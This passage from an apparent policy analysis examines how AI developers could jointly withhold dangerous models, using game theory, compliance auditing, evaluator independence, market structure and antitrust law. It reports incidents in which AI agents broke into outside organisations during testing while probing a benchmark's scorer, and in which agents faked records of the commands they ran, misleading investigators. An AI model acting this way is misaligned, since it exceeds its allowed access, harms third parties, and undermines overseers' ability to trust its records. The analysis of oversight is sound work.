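- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that it learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) published its first account.
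- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

A duty to report incidents would not have warned rivals before 20 July, because until then OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. A duty to report smaller escapes from test environments could have warned them weeks earlier, but only if OpenAI had recognised those escapes as important. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI's openness is weak evidence of what a developer would voluntarily disclose about a flaw that no outsider had noticed.

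The explanation also changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark. In August, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A rival that relied on the July explanation might have searched its own records for the wrong behavior.

### What rivals did with the news

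The break-ins that Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had therefore missed them for about three months, but a public description of the behaviour was enough for it to find them within days.

Google did not disclose Gemini's May attacks until September, so its rivals could not learn from them during the summer. ITPro described "a wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Meta explained its delay of the Muse model only in general terms, so other developers could not tell from the explanation what behaviour to test for.

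The disclosures led companies to search their records and secure their test environments. No developer announced that it was withholding a finished model because of what another had found. The incidents took place during testing, so rivals could reasonably treat them as failures of isolation rather than reasons to withhold a model. However, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. On that view, better test isolation would not solve the problem for a rival whose models were misaligned in the same way.

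### When shared evidence reassures wrongly

A company can become too confident when its system passes a rival's test. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that two companies' systems share a flaw that would cause an accident. A test misses the flaw 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If one company runs the test and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 11 per cent. If the other company then finds nothing with an independent test of the same quality, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. But if the second company repeats the first company's test, it will miss any flaw the first company missed, so the chance stays at about 11 per cent.

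With H = 800, the expected loss is about 91 if the chance of misalignment is 11 per cent and 30 if it is 4 per cent. The threshold for withholding is 60, so companies that mistook a repeated test for an independent one would deploy a system that they should jointly withhold.

The 2025 exercise shows that even different tests have blind spots. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI warned that other models might have weaknesses the test did not cover, so Claude's high score is limited reassurance. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite bias, since its researchers built them around Claude's known problems. A shared test may also lose its value if every developer trains its models to pass it.

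Independent assessors who work with several developers could pass lessons between them without revealing trade secrets. METR has investigated OpenAI's incident and is now investigating Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). But if every company relies on the same assessor, they also share its blind spots. The terms of an investigation can also limit what it finds. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May.

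Ehsan raises a commercial version of the problem, in which two dominant developers certify each other. This makes it harder for smaller companies to compete but does little to improve safety.

### The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the talks dated from Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that the talks began before Amodei's essay. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment,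 so the public account comes largely from OpenAI and unnamed sources.

Hassabis wanted a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before their release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could collect findings from all the developers without giving any of them direct access to a rival's unreleased models. The talks seemed to be about this kind of cooperation rather than an agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

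Lehane said the three companies did not need the antitrust waiver that Anthropic had proposed, according to Business Today. He cited airlines' cooperation on safety as a precedent. The companies also have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat data were unlikely to break antitrust law. By autumn the three companies hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

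Signers of the Paris call in November promised more broadly to report known risks. Non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews. The exception for sensitive results could be large, because companies often treat as sensitive the details a rival would need to find or repair the same flaw.

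## Checking that a rival is really withholding its system

A company that withholds a system because its rivals have promised to do the same needs evidence that they are keeping the promise. It has to know that each rival has the system it claims to be withholding, that customers cannot reach that system, and that the rival is not using it internally. A promise from a company with nothing to withhold has little value. A developer may also have a stronger system than the one it has declared.

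Internal use is the hardest of these to check, because it takes place on the company's own computers and looks much like its other work. For example, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack and closed it to its own researchers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could report this only as OpenAI's statement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, because they had no access to the model. The terms of their investigation also excluded whether the model might have shaped OpenAI's products indirectly, such as by generating training data for other models.

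Internal use matters most when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a withheld system makes its owner's research one and a half times as fast. A company that secretly used it during a six-month hold would make nine months' progress while its honest rivals made six, and its customers would notice nothing. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the extra three months could decide who leads when the hold ends.

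Outsiders currently learn about internal use mostly from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company then suspended access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey and the company's own monitoring for signs that research was accelerating.

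### Methods available now

The easiest method is to watch what rivals sell. Product announcements, price lists and the models available through an API are public, so checking them exposes no secrets. A developer would see a general release within hours, but might miss a confidential trial with a few customers and would learn nothing about internal use.

When METR reviewed Anthropic in 2025, it worked from documents the company shared, written answers and interviews with key employees. An embedded evaluator, with a desk and a company laptop, can also look for things nobody thought to provide, such as signs that a research team is still using a model that is supposed to be on hold. Embedding misses whatever the company keeps off the systems it opens to evaluators, and it exposes more secrets than any other method. An evaluator who works for several developers also becomes a target for thieves.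 In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, one of them the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

An auditor can reduce that exposure by telling rivals only whether a company has complied or breached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader form of audit. Outsiders with deep, secure access to private information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against standards. Auditors could check a hold in the same way and keep the evidence to themselves. Rivals would then have to trust a verdict they could not examine, and if the accused company disputed it, nobody could judge who was right. The signers would need to define a breach in writing and name somebody to hear appeals. None of this takes new technology, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that standards are at an early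 stage. It also warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

Employees often know about internal use of a system before any outsider could. A whistleblower programme gives them a safe way to report a breach, and can work even when the company hides evidence from its auditors. It will miss a breach by a small, loyal team, and a report may be mistaken or reveal trade secrets unrelated to the hold. The weak point at present is protection for employees who report. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to stay silent.

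### Accounting for computing power

Large AI models run on specialised chips, which are easier to count than software. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system to assure governments that nobody was using large numbers of these chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. It has three parts:

- Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for an inspector to retrieve later.
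- The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights.
- Inspectors monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

The design keeps models and data confidential and leaves consumer devices alone, but it relies on solutions to technical problems that Shavit identified without claiming to have solved them all. It deals with training, whereas a withheld system has usually finished training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also focuses on training and leaves the detection of unauthorised deployment to future work, perhaps through licences built into the hardware. In principle, an inspector could compare Shavit's snapshots with the weights of the withheld model, but a company could defeat an exact comparison by altering the weights slightly.

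*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips, checks elsewhere in the data centre and checks that rely on people, so a company would have to defeat several at once. Inspectors could tap network connections, estimate computing activity with physical sensors, and rerun a sample of the recorded work to see whether the results match. Rerunning the work requires a model to produce exactly the same output twice, which is itself a technical problem.

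Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet feasible, but argued that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. They wrote mainly about agreements between states, which can insist on inspections, whereas competing companies would have to admit the inspectors voluntarily.

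A cruder form of accounting needs no special hardware. The auditor adds up the chip time that a company spends on customers, declared training runs and approved research, and compares the sum with the total available. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and the auditor can account for 98 per cent of their use. The remainder equals 10,000 chips running continuously, which might be enough for a large group of research agents. The company could also label forbidden work as something permitted, or rent chips elsewhere under another name. The audit would also reveal how the company divides its computing power between research and customers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing information among the things Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

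### Deterrence and false alarms

No combination of these methods will catch every breach, but a pact can survive without perfect detection. Suppose a secret breach is worth G to a company, and the others discover it with probability d and impose a penalty F. Cheating is unprofitable on average if d × F is greater than G. In the two-company prisoner's dilemma, a bond just above 20 was enough to deter cheating because detection was certain. If the chance of detection were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 80, which is four-fifths of the value of the whole market.

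Detection becomes more likely the longer a breach lasts. A method with a 5 per cent chance of catching a breach each month has a 26 per cent chance of catching it within six months and 46 per cent within a year, though the gain from cheating also grows with time. To be deterred, a company must also believe that its rivals would impose the penalty, and a deposit paid in advance is more convincing than a threat to sue.

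In an assurance game, a company gains nothing by cheating on a rival that withholds, so monitoring is useful mainly because it builds each company's confidence in the other. With H = 800 and a shared flaw, a company needed to be 71 per cent sure that its rival would withhold. Suppose it is only 60 per cent sure, and an audit would catch a cheating rival half the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result raises its confidence to 75 per cent, which is above the threshold. Even a fairly weak audit can therefore make it possible for two companies to withhold together when both would prefer to.

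Even rare false alarms can threaten such a pact. An auditor that checks five companies every month makes 60 checks a year. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If one reported breach releases every company from its commitment, as it might under a conditional pledge, a pact between five honest companies has the same chance of dissolving within a year.

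Requiring a second, independent check to confirm each alarm would reduce the annual chance of a false accusation to about 0.6 per cent. But if each check catches only half of real breaches, requiring both cuts the detection rate from 50 to 25 per cent and doubles the penalty needed for deterrence. A better approach would be to treat an alarm as grounds for a closer inspection, with the hold continuing until the inspectors report or a deadline passes. Most alarms would be false if cheating was rare. For example, if one company in 200 was in breach in a given month and the check caught half of breaches, about four alarms in five would be mistaken.

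### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with six outside organisations between them, including METR, which had agreements with both. The table is based on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (a Reuters report) and thezvi's account of OpenAI's programme.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
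|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model tests and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with less access than METR |
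| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer without detection | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
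| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the widest access at Anthropic, where six of its employees work on roughly the terms that Amodei proposed in September. It may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Reuters had reported days earlier that both developers were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

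OpenAI's terms are narrower, although Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to meet employees whom the company had not already approved, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

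None of these assignments requires an evaluator to check that a company is keeping a model out of use. Apollo will come closest when it reviews records of internal use at OpenAI, but it will be looking for attempts by models to subvert their developer. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious obstacle, since a fully withheld model is internal-only. At Anthropic, METR could in principle check the company's promise not to use a new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days.

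Payment also varies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, Tom's Guide reported. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one client's goodwill.

The number of evaluators may limit this work more than money does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Checking one withheld model would be a much smaller task than auditing everything Anthropic does, but evaluators would still have to search the whole company for places where staff might be using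 the model.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders can learn under such conditions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to fill gaps and answer questions their drafts had raised. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

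The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would include running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the main model or examine its training.

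OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of its errors went unnoticed for some time. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had also run on Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while a different command ran in its place. The fakes were small experiments, and the investigators found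 no agent that had successfully erased its history. But an auditor checking a hold would depend on the same kind of records, and a misaligned system might falsify evidence of its own use without anyone at the company knowing.

### Evaluators chosen by the company

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and critics doubt that an evaluator in that position can be independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

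Commercial ties are one reason to doubt evaluators' independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Yet Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, though Goodfire declined.

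The problem remains even if an evaluator takes no money from the company, because it still needs the company to let it back in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but a reader cannot tell how much this pressure changed the text.

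Evaluators chosen by a company can publish bad news about it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report and said it expected the company to update the public version. It also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. But a company can fix such weaknesses, and it would have much more reason to resist a finding that it had broken a joint hold, which could bring a large penalty and free its rivals from the hold.

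A joint agreement could reduce this pressure by having the signers choose the auditor together. They could pay the auditor from a common fund and appoint it for a fixed term, so that no company could dismiss it during a hold. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent already have this protection, because they work for the regulator and the bank does not choose them. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies could appoint it jointly, but OpenAI would first have to let it look beyond a single training run.

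## How the number and kind of competitors affects restraint

If Anthropic and OpenAI jointly appointed an auditor, it could tell each company whether the other was withholding risky systems, but not whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers were. As more companies become able to build dangerous systems, each has to trust more competitors.

### Trusting every rival at once

In the two-company assurance game (H = 800, with a shared flaw), a company withholds only if it is at least 5/7 (71 per cent) sure that its rival will too. Suppose, as a simplification, that the payoffs stay the same as more companies join, so each must be at least 5/7 sure that all the others will withhold. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be about 92 per cent likely to withhold when there are five companies (0.92⁴ ≈ 5/7), and about 96 per cent likely when there are ten.

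Assuming that payoffs stay fixed as the number of companies grows overstates the prospects for restraint in large groups. When n companies share the market, each gets a smaller part of it after a joint hold, while a company that deploys alone still takes all of it. Restraint is the best reply to restraint only if the expected loss pH exceeds V(1 − 1/n) + c, which is 60 with two companies, 90 with five and 100 with ten. At H = 1,000, a company with one rival needs to be 56 per cent sure that the rival will hold, but a company with four rivals needs each of them to be about 95 per cent likely to hold.

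Rivals that react to the same news will not decide independently. If a warning from a government or a shared auditor led either all of them or none of them to withhold their systems, the required confidence would fall back towards its level in the two-company game.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more companies also makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge the danger, even if none cares about profit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered agents who want only the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each agent acts on its own judgement, the action happens more often than is best, because a single agent who is too optimistic is enough to cause it.

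Suppose that a system is dangerous and that each company able to release it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases it is 41 per cent with five companies (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65 per cent with ten. Companies that use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. If they always err together, the chance is 10 per cent.

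*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that discourages acting alone in such cases. If five companies released a system only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent. However, all five would have to examine the system first, and developers have not given rivals that kind of access to unreleased models.

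Conformity can also block a good decision when most of the group wrongly opposes it. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues for independent action and notes that the original paper on the curse concedes that history does not clearly support its principle of conformity.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions (Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*). The bidder with the highest estimate wins and may therefore pay too much. A bidder who knows this bids less. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who make a similar allowance largely escape the unilateralist's curse.

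A developer could treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that a system is dangerous. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each of five companies independently judges it correctly nine times out of ten. If one company thinks the system is safe and the other four think it is dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous are 729 to 1. But the optimistic company can draw this conclusion only if it knows that the others have examined a comparable system. If they have released nothing because they have nothing ready, it can learn very little from their silence.

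### Repeated play

Developers release new models every few months, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (H = 400), two companies could each promise to withhold until the other deploys, and to deploy in every round after that. Each company earns 40 a round while both keep the promise, but a company that breaks it earns 60 once and 10 in each later round.

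Let δ be the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the promise earns 40 every round, while breaking it earns 60 once and 10 in each later round. Keeping it is at least as good when 40/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 10δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. Fear of losing the other's cooperation can therefore sustain restraint without a contract, even though neither company would have any reason to hold back in a single round. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival takes two rounds to notice a breach, the company that broke its promise earns 60 twice, and δ must be at least 0.63.

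The table adds the effect of numbers. Its last column divides the market among all the companies, as in the earlier five-company example.

| Companies | Confidence needed in each rival (H = 800, payoffs fixed) | Chance that at least one wrongly judges a dangerous system safe | Lowest δ that sustains restraint (H = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 85% | 27% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 0.63 |
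| 10 | 96% | 65% | 0.67 |

A company's δ depends on its patience and on whether it expects a next round. If it would normally value the next round at 0.9 but sees a 60 per cent chance that the present one will settle the race, its δ is 0.36 and it will break the promise. A company may also win the race by deploying first. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a company that breaks the promise has some chance of permanently taking the whole market, which is worth 100 a round, and otherwise earns 10 a round. Breaking the promise is the better choice once that chance passes about 31 per cent.

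Companies that expect AI to automate AI research have reason to think in these terms. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's stock market prospectus makes this automation the core of the business plan and warns that the company would lose to its rivals without it. A company that holds this belief about a particular system has little to fear from retaliation in later rounds. Repeated play therefore supports restraint better for ordinary products than for the systems that worry people most.

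### The market at the end of 2026

No developer has yet taken a lasting lead. In the weeks after the prospectus appeared in late October, thezvi considered Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model, at least until OpenAI's next releases. Google then finished a series of four Gemini 4 releases in about a month. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post from Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

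*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November estimate that the American companies are only months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to closed models than that upper limit suggests. They trail by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

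The longer a hold lasts, the more companies have to join it. A six-week hold uses up about a third of a four-month lead over open-weight models, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to impose would use up half to three-quarters. Beyond four months, a comparable model could be online for anyone to copy unless the open-weight developers held back too. That lead is an average, and open-weight models may lag further in the abilities that would trigger a hold, such as hacking. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas Anthropic could suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because they ran under its control.

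Even a leading developer that manages to withhold a model can lose ground to competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### Investors and fixed bills

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

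Large fixed costs make delaying a release more expensive. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That $70 billion is about 86 per cent of the company's annualised revenue at the end of October, which Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* put at $81 billion. More than 80 per cent of revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A long hold on releases would reduce that revenue but leave most of the bills unchanged.

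Anthropic could still afford to wait some months, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The founders together control a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

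Some developers own part of a rival. Mint reported that Google owns around 13 per cent of Anthropic. This weakens Google's incentive to defect, because Google bears part of Anthropic's losses. In the dilemma with H = 400, a company with a 13 per cent stake in its rival earns 45.2 if both withhold and 54.8 if it deploys alone. The stake cuts the gain from deploying alone from 20 to 9.6, and a 25 per cent stake would remove it. However, Google also has an interest in Anthropic's growth, because it sells Anthropic computing services under a contract worth $111 billion.

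### Whether buyers already reward safety

Zuckerberg thinks competition makes a coordinated slowdown unnecessary. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote on 15 September, arguing that customers will choose agents they can trust and that developers face "significant" liability for harm (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse without asking others to go first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, described his position as close to that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

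The argument works best for faults that buyers can see. Suppose an accident costs every company 400, and costs the careless company an extra sum in lost customers and damages. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident, deploying alone becomes unattractive only when that extra sum exceeds 200, twice the value of the whole market. If customers noticed the fault at once and left, a loss of 20 would be enough. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, but probably not a flaw that appears once in a million tasks, and they never see a model that its developer uses only internally.

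Customers may also blame the wrong company. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the whole industry suffers for one company's carelessness, that company has less market incentive to be careful.

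Liability has a mixed record at Meta. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The sum is large enough to influence a board, but the settlement came long after the products had gained their users.

Amodei also relies on market-like pressure, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race to build more capable systems also spurs its rivals on, and that it could set a good example from second place. But Amodei also wrote in his essay that only a law could ensure widespread compliance,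 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Leaders, entrants and China

A pact would be easier if only two companies had to agree. The newsletter writer Alberto argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, that others will struggle to catch up, and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. Google's autumn releases and the four-month lag of open models weaken this claim. It may still hold for a few months at a time, if only two or three companies can build a system with a particular dangerous ability.

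Critics suspect that such an arrangement would benefit the leaders. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But he argues that all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, warned that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let the incumbents write them and shut others out.

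Whether restraint protects the leaders' advantage depends on its terms. An agreement that binds only the leaders gives entrants time to catch up. A cap on capability also lets followers catch up, since they can keep improving until they reach the level where the leaders stopped. A limit on the speed of progress, which is closer to what Amodei proposes, would preserve the leaders' advantage if it applied equally to everyone.

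Fixed costs are also a barrier for small companies. If evaluators, secure computing and legal advice cost every member $100 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.1 per cent of its annualised revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend all of its revenue. A pact could avoid this by applying only to companies whose systems pass a capability threshold. Monitoring that uses a fixed share of computing power, like OpenAI's 20 per cent, burdens small companies less because its cost rises with company size.

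According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that writes its rules before naming its members, and said a safety framework without China could not be fully global. The Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. Both papers are state media and have an interest in making these objections, because Chinese developers would gain if only American ones slowed down. But Amodei's plan does leave China until its last step, and he wrote in his essay that he wants to widen the American lead. If Chinese developers have systems with the same flaws, a pact that treats them as outsiders leaves everyone exposed to those flaws.

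### A safety pact and a cartel need the same conditions

Price fixing is also easier with few competitors. Suppose n companies with equivalent products agree to charge a high price, and a cheat could take the whole market for one round before a price war wiped out everyone's profits. Each company gets 1/n of the profit under the agreement, so the agreement survives if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 with two companies, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. Detecting cheating quickly, owning shares in one another and holding regular meetings between executives can help sustain either kind of agreement.

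Companies could profit from a joint hold even on a safe system. If the hold let them sell old models for longer and postpone spending on new ones, the cost of waiting, c, could be negative. Their customers would get improvements more slowly. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions.

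Prices show little sign of a cartel so far. The cost of processing a given amount of text with AI at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to the research firm Morningstar. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 per cent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September. Companies would have little to gain from a false alarm if they named the flaw that worried them, kept competing on price and resumed releases once they had fixed it. An open-ended agreement to slow down, with no named danger, would be much easier to abuse.

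## What competition law allows rivals to agree

An agreement among developers to withhold a dangerous system can look just like a cartel's cut in output. A good motive does not settle how a US court will treat it, because courts judge agreements between competitors by their effect on competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that withholds a system on its own does not break it. Companies that hold back in parallel do not break it either, unless a court concludes from their contacts and conduct that they had an understanding.

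Breaking US antitrust law can be a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for plain price fixing and similar schemes. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists a new lawsuit over an alleged slowdown by AI developers. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if an agreement to withhold a system were illegal, developers could not rely on the courts to collect a bond meant to make cheating unprofitable.

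### Two tests and a rule about side promises

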